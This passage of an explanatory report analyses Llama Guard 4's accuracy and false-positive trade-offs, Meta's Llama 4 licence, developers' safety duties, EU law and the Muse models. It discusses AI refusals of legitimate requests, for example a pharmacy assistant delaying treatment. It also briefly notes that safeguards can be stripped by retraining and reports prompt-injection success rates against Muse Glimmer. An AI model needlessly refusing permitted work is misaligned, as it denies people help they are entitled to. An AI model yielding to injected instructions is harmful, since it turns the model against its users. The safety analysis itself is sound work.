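| Text in seven other languages | 43% | 3% | 57 | 297 |
| One image | 41% | 9% | 59 | 891 |
| Several images | 61% | 9% | 39 | 891 |

In English, the filter stops 69 harmful requests and lets 31 through. It also blocks 1,089 of the 9,900 legitimate requests, or 11%. Only about 6% of the requests it blocks are harmful, because legitimate requests outnumber harmful ones 99 to 1. Ordinary questions about toys may well trigger the filter less often than the safe answers in Meta's test did, so a developer should measure the false-positive rate on the product's own traffic.

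The seven other languages are French, German, Hindi, Italian, Portuguese, Spanish and Thai. The filter flags less content in them than in English, both harmful and harmless. Its detection rate in these languages is 2 percentage points lower than Llama Guard 3's, whereas in English it is 4 points higher. Meta gives no figures for the other four of Llama 4's twelve languages, so the newer filter does not clearly close the gap its predecessor left. Developers in other markets have even less information. *PL-Guard* (2025) introduced a hand-labelled safety test for Polish because it found that significant gaps persisted for such languages.

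Accuracy also depends on the hazard. In an independent multilingual test, *Lost in Localization* (2025), Llama Guard 4 scored 62.7 on self-harm, 38.9 on violence and 0.6 on insults. The insults score is low mostly because none of Meta's 14 categories covers ordinary rudeness, though a school could write a category for it. The violence score is more worrying because Meta's list includes violent crimes and Llama Guard 3 had scored 59.5. A developer who replaced Llama Guard 3 with Llama Guard 4 could lose protection against violent content without noticing.

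These figures support Meta's statement that no single guardrail suits every use. In the English example, the filter blocks about 16 legitimate requests for each harmful one it stops. That is worthwhile only if letting a harmful request through does at least 16 times as much damage as refusing a legitimate one. A public chatbot that might otherwise explain how to make a nerve agent easily meets that condition, but an AI assistant used only by trained pharmacy staff probably doesn't, and its refusals could delay a patient's treatment.

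The balance also depends on how often users send harmful requests. If 10% of requests were harmful instead of 1%, the same filter would block only 1.4 legitimate requests for each harmful one it stopped. A filter that blocks too many legitimate requests in an office where harmful ones are rare could therefore be reasonable for a product that is constantly attacked.

Adding a second filter, as Meta recommends, would stop more harmful answers but also refuse more legitimate users. If the developer ran Llama Guard 4 on both requests and answers, with the same error rates for each and no link between their mistakes, about 10 of the 100 harmful requests would still end in a harmful answer, and about 2,060 legitimate users would be refused. If the two filters tended to make the same mistakes, the second would improve safety less and add fewer refusals.

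## Who is responsible once the model is downloaded

A developer can use Llama 4 legally without installing any of these filters. The binding terms are in Meta's *LLAMA 4 COMMUNITY LICENSE AGREEMENT* (2025), which developers accept by clicking a button or by using the model. The licence does not mention the Developer Use Guide, Llama Guard or any of Meta's other protections.

### What the licence requires

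The licence lets developers use, change and redistribute Llama 4 for free. In return, they must obey the law, follow the Acceptable Use Policy, include a copy of the licence with any product that contains the model, and prominently display the words "Built with Llama". Meta explains in its FAQ that a mention on the last page of a four-page article would not be prominent enough. Meta gives no comparable instruction about filters, perhaps partly because outsiders can't check for a filter as easily as they can for a label.

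The licence also covers the manuals that accompany Llama 4, and somebody could argue that the guide is one of them. The licence would then let developers copy the guide but would not oblige them to follow it.

Under Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* (2025), developers agree not to use Llama 4, or allow others to use it, for many purposes, including violence, fraud, malware, unlicensed medical practice and the operation of critical infrastructure. For example, an electricity company may not use Llama 4 to manage a city's grid.

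The words "allow others" give developers a reason to install filters. If a stranger got the toy shop's chatbot to write malware, Meta could argue that the shop had allowed a prohibited use. A filter would help the shop show that it had tried to prevent this. But the policy doesn't define "allow", so it is unclear how much a developer has to do.

Developers also agree not to intentionally circumvent or remove safety measures. This plainly covers someone who retrains Llama 4 to stop refusing harmful requests, but probably not someone who never installs Llama Guard, since they haven't removed anything.

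| Subject | Binding terms | Meta's recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| Filters | None | Check all inputs and outputs |
| Built-in safety measures | Do not intentionally circumvent or remove them | Tailor safety to the product |
| Testing | None | Test each product before release |
| Use of AI | Do not present outputs as human-generated | Tell users they are dealing with an AI system |
| Known dangers | Disclose them appropriately to users | Give users a way to report problems |

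Under these terms, developers only have to disclose the dangers they know about, so one who tests a product thoroughly may have more to disclose than one who doesn't test it at all.

The licence also leaves most of the legal risk with the developer. Meta supplies Llama 4 "as is", makes the developer "solely responsible" for deciding whether it is suitable, and excludes its own liability for lost profits and indirect damages. The developer must indemnify Meta, which means covering its losses, against third-party claims over the developer's use of the model. If the toy shop's chatbot wrongly told a customer that a toy with small magnets was safe for a toddler, and the family sued Meta, the shop would have to cover Meta's losses. The family could still sue because it never agreed to the licence.

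### The model card's division of labour

In the Llama 4 model card, Meta (2025) says its task is to align the model's safety for "a standard set of risks". It says developers are then "in the driver seat", defining their own policies and adding the safeguards they need. Meta had dropped the "driver seat" phrase from its September 2024 guide but restored it in this model card.

Meta's share of the responsibility includes safety training, red teaming and extra work on three critical risks: weapons (chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive), child safety and cyberattacks. Meta concludes that Llama 4 does not plausibly enable catastrophic cyberattacks. It describes its weapons tests but doesn't state the results.

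Developers are responsible for safety when they use Llama 4 in ways Meta doesn't support or hasn't tested, such as in a language outside the twelve it supports or with more than five images at once. For example, a company takes on this responsibility if it fine-tunes the model for Polish or asks it to compare six photographs of a damaged car. Staying within the limits doesn't transfer responsibility to Meta, which asks developers to carry out safety tests before they release any application.

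Developers' own tests are particularly important because Meta tested Llama for common uses, such as chatbots and questions about images, together with Llama Guard 3, which filtered both prompts and responses. The results therefore don't describe a product without the filter. Suppose the model alone gave harmful answers to 10% of hostile prompts and the filter caught 70% of those answers. Meta would measure a failure rate of 3%, but a developer who left out the filter would get 10%. The model card doesn't report the actual failure rate with or without the filter. Meta also tested the models themselves for weaknesses in handling long inputs, several languages and code, but the card doesn't include those results either.

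The *Meta Transparency Report*, published in December 2025 by Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, shows the same gap. The centre graded Meta's public disclosures on 100 indicators and gave Meta 31 points. One indicator covered the safety measures Meta had applied in post-training, the stage after a model's initial training on large amounts of data. The evidence was a statement that Meta used "the right level of safety data at each stage" and a description of Llama Guard. The graders gave no credit because they found the statement too vague and classed Llama Guard, a separate model, as a post-deployment mitigation.

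Developers get the safety training automatically when they download Llama 4, but they have to add Llama Guard themselves. Meta describes some of the safety training in the model card, including the use of borderline and adversarial prompts. But Meta earned no point for disclosing how much post-training measures reduced the risks, so developers cannot tell how much protection the model provides by itself.

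Meta earned points for recommending Llama Guard to developers and for publishing the Developer Use Guide. The second point is weak evidence of the guide's quality, since a company could also earn it by stating that it had no such documentation. Meta earned no point for disclosing how it protects its own products against adversarial attacks. Outsiders can therefore learn more about the precautions Meta wants developers to take than about those it takes itself.

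Developers who rent the model from a cloud company may also have to add the filter. Google Cloud's *Llama 4 Scout 17B-16E* warns customers that its managed service for the model does not use Llama Guard, unlike its service for earlier Llama versions. A customer who moved to Llama 4 without reading this could lose that protection. To restore it, they have to set up Llama Guard separately and send it the prompts and responses. Google's version of Scout accepts about 1.3 million tokens, roughly ten times the filter's limit, so the customer would also have to split very long inputs.

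### What Meta can check after download

Meta cannot see a downloaded model's inputs or outputs, so it cannot directly check whether a developer is running Llama Guard, has set it up correctly, or has switched it off after complaints about refusals.

Meta therefore has to rely heavily on other people to discover breaches of the Acceptable Use Policy and report them to an email address it provides. A user might notice that a chatbot produces hateful text, but could not easily tell whether the developer had no filter or one that failed. A fraudster who uses Llama privately to write scam messages has no customers who might report the misuse, and the victims are unlikely to know which model wrote the messages.

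If Meta finds a breach, it may end the licence, and the developer must delete the model. Meta would have to trust the developer to do so or go to court. It is unclear how often Meta has tried to enforce the policy, because Stanford CRFM found no enforcement statistics and no disclosure of how Meta enforces it.

### Whether responsibility shifted in 2025

Most of the developers' duties predate the 2025 guide, although its new title and driver-seat language could give the impression that Meta moved responsibility to developers that year. The July 2023 guide already made developers responsible for assessing the risks of their products, and the 2024 editions added firm wording on languages, connected tools and images. The binding terms also changed little in this respect. Meta's *LLAMA 2 Community License* (2023) and Meta's *Llama 3.2 Community License* both made the Acceptable Use Policy part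 of the agreement in nearly the same words as the Llama 4 licence.

Some of the limits changed. Meta raised the number of supported languages from eight to twelve, so developers alone were responsible for slightly fewer languages. The five-image limit gave developers a new responsibility, but it came with the model's new ability to handle several images.

The larger change was in the model's behaviour. Meta reduced Llama 4's needless refusals and made it follow system prompts more closely. When a model refuses less by default, developers have to add more of the limits a particular product needs, as with the children's homework helper.

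Because Llama 4 is easier to steer, a developer can tell it to discuss only fractions and expect it to comply more reliably. Easier steering also helps developers who want fewer limits. Meta's changes therefore gave developers more control over safety in practice and made careless set-up riskier, while their formal duties stayed much the same. Llama 4 refuses fewer harmless prompts, but that does not by itself mean it answers more harmful ones.

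### The case for and against this division

Only the developer knows what a product is for and who will use it, so Meta cannot write rules on medical advice that suit both a hospital and a toy shop. Meta's lack of access also gives developers privacy, which the hospital would lose if Meta monitored its traffic to check for filters.

New America criticized the guide in 2023 but accepted this division of responsibility. Meta was relying on developers to imagine how people might abuse their products, test the products by attacking them, and fix what they found. The think tank wrote that this is "a lot to ask, but it is not too much", since many security flaws come from a lack of care. But it warned that even developers with the best intentions might struggle.

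Other critics worried about people with bad intentions. Axios' *Meta releases more security guidelines for AI models* (2023) reported that critics thought the Llama 2 guide insufficient for managing misuse of an open model "in the wild". Clearer instructions would help a well-meaning team, but a fraudster can download the model and ignore the guide. The only remaining safeguards are those in the model, and a fraudster with enough skill can remove them with further training.

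Small developers may want to follow the advice but lack the means. In the same Axios article, Joseph Spisak, then Meta's director of product management for generative AI, said there was "no real ground truth" for evaluating these models. If Meta found evaluation difficult, small developers will probably find it harder.

Filters also need computing power. Llama Guard 4 uses 12 billion parameters for every token, compared with 17 billion for Llama 4 Scout. If a request and its answer are equally long, checking the request alone and then both together takes about as much computation as Scout needs to read the request and write the answer. The filter should still cost less to run than Scout, because models process existing text more efficiently than they write new text, but the added cost is substantial for a small company.

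Meta could reduce the problem by using the licence to require a suitable filter in products offered to the public. Fraudsters would ignore the requirement, and Meta still couldn't see who complied. But ordinary companies would have a stronger reason to install a filter, and Meta would have clear grounds to act after an incident. The requirement would have to let each company choose its own filter and categories.

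The argument for leaving safety to developers is strongest where the right answer depends on the product, as with medical advice or rude jokes. It is much weaker for instructions on making a nerve agent, which are dangerous in any public product. For such instructions, the model's safety without any filter matters most, and Meta has published little about it.

### Duties under EU law

The EU's AI Act places duties on both Meta and developers. A company that supplies a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, tell developers what they need to know about the model's abilities and limits, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. These rules took effect in August 2025. Meta released Llama 4 before then, so it has until August 2027 to bring that model into compliance. Open-source models are exempt from some of the documentation duties, but Llama 4's licence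 probably has too many restrictions to qualify.

Under the EU AI Act, a developer who builds a chatbot must make sure users know they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious. The notice that Meta recommended in its guides is therefore a legal duty in the EU. The Act sets much stricter requirements for high-risk products, such as software that screens job applicants.

Meta's own terms keep many European companies from reaching this stage. The Acceptable Use Policy does not grant people who live in the EU, or companies based there, the right to use Llama 4's multimodal models, which accept images as well as text. Scout and Maverick are both multimodal, so a German toy shop may not build a chatbot on either. An American competitor may build one, even with staff in a German office, and offer it to German customers.

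### The guide and the Muse models

Meta has several newer models, and developers can download only some of them. Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026) described Muse Spark as proprietary, with open models to follow. The first of the newer models released with open weights was Muse Glimmer, a small model for agents that run on a user's own computer. Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) announced it on 10 August.

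In October, Meta released the weights of a much larger model, Muse Spark Open, which PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) identifies as version 1.2 of Muse Spark. It has 816 billion parameters, and Meta advertises that it can run on a high-end Apple desktop computer. Meta gave the model extra safety training before release, according to Chen's *Meta releases Muse Spark Open weights, reversing its closed course with conditions* (2026). Kitson's *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (2026) reported that Meta wants to keep the more advanced Muse Wonder proprietary.

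| Model | Available by | Access |
|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark (first version) | April 2026 | Proprietary |
| Muse Glimmer | August 2026 | Open-weight |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | September 2026 | Through Meta's hosted service |
| Muse Spark Open (version 1.2) | October 2026 | Open-weight |
| Muse Wonder | October 2026 | Proprietary |

Muse does not appear to have its own use guide. In August and September 2026, the menu on Meta's developer site listed the Muse models but only one use guide, the Developer Use Guide. Nothing there indicated that Meta had revised the guide for Muse.

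Meta's model card, *Muse Glimmer 30B GGUF*, contains much of the same advice as the Llama 4 card but doesn't name the guide or Llama Guard. Meta "strongly" recommends adding guardrails and asks developers to run their own safety tests. Meta again tested the model together with filters but didn't identify them this time, so a developer cannot recreate the tested system.

In other respects the Glimmer card is more informative. Meta names the kinds of safety training it used, including examples of resisting prompt injection and rewards for following its policies. This partly provides the kind of disclosure that Stanford CRFM found missing for Llama 4. Meta also recommends that agents ask a person to confirm any action they cannot undo, such as a payment. Developers have good reason to follow this advice, because attacks on Glimmer succeeded 28.4% of the time in Siren AgentDojo, one of the safety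 benchmarks in the card. The rates for two rival models of similar size were 25.6% and 40.3%.

The binding terms for Glimmer are looser than those for Llama 4. Meta released it under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence that doesn't list prohibited uses or exclude European companies. The card refers to a usage policy, but Apache 2.0 doesn't oblige anyone to follow it. Meta also makes developers responsible for assessing and reducing the risks if people under 18 may use their product, so the maker of the homework helper would have to do this before launch.

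Muse Spark 1.3 runs on Meta's own servers, and developers reach it through the Meta Model API. Meta can therefore filter prompts and answers itself, which it cannot do with a downloaded model. The September home page of Meta's developer site does not explain which protections Meta applies and which it leaves to the customer. Developers have reason to find out before they leave out their own filters, because a hosted model can come without any, as Google's Llama 4 service does.
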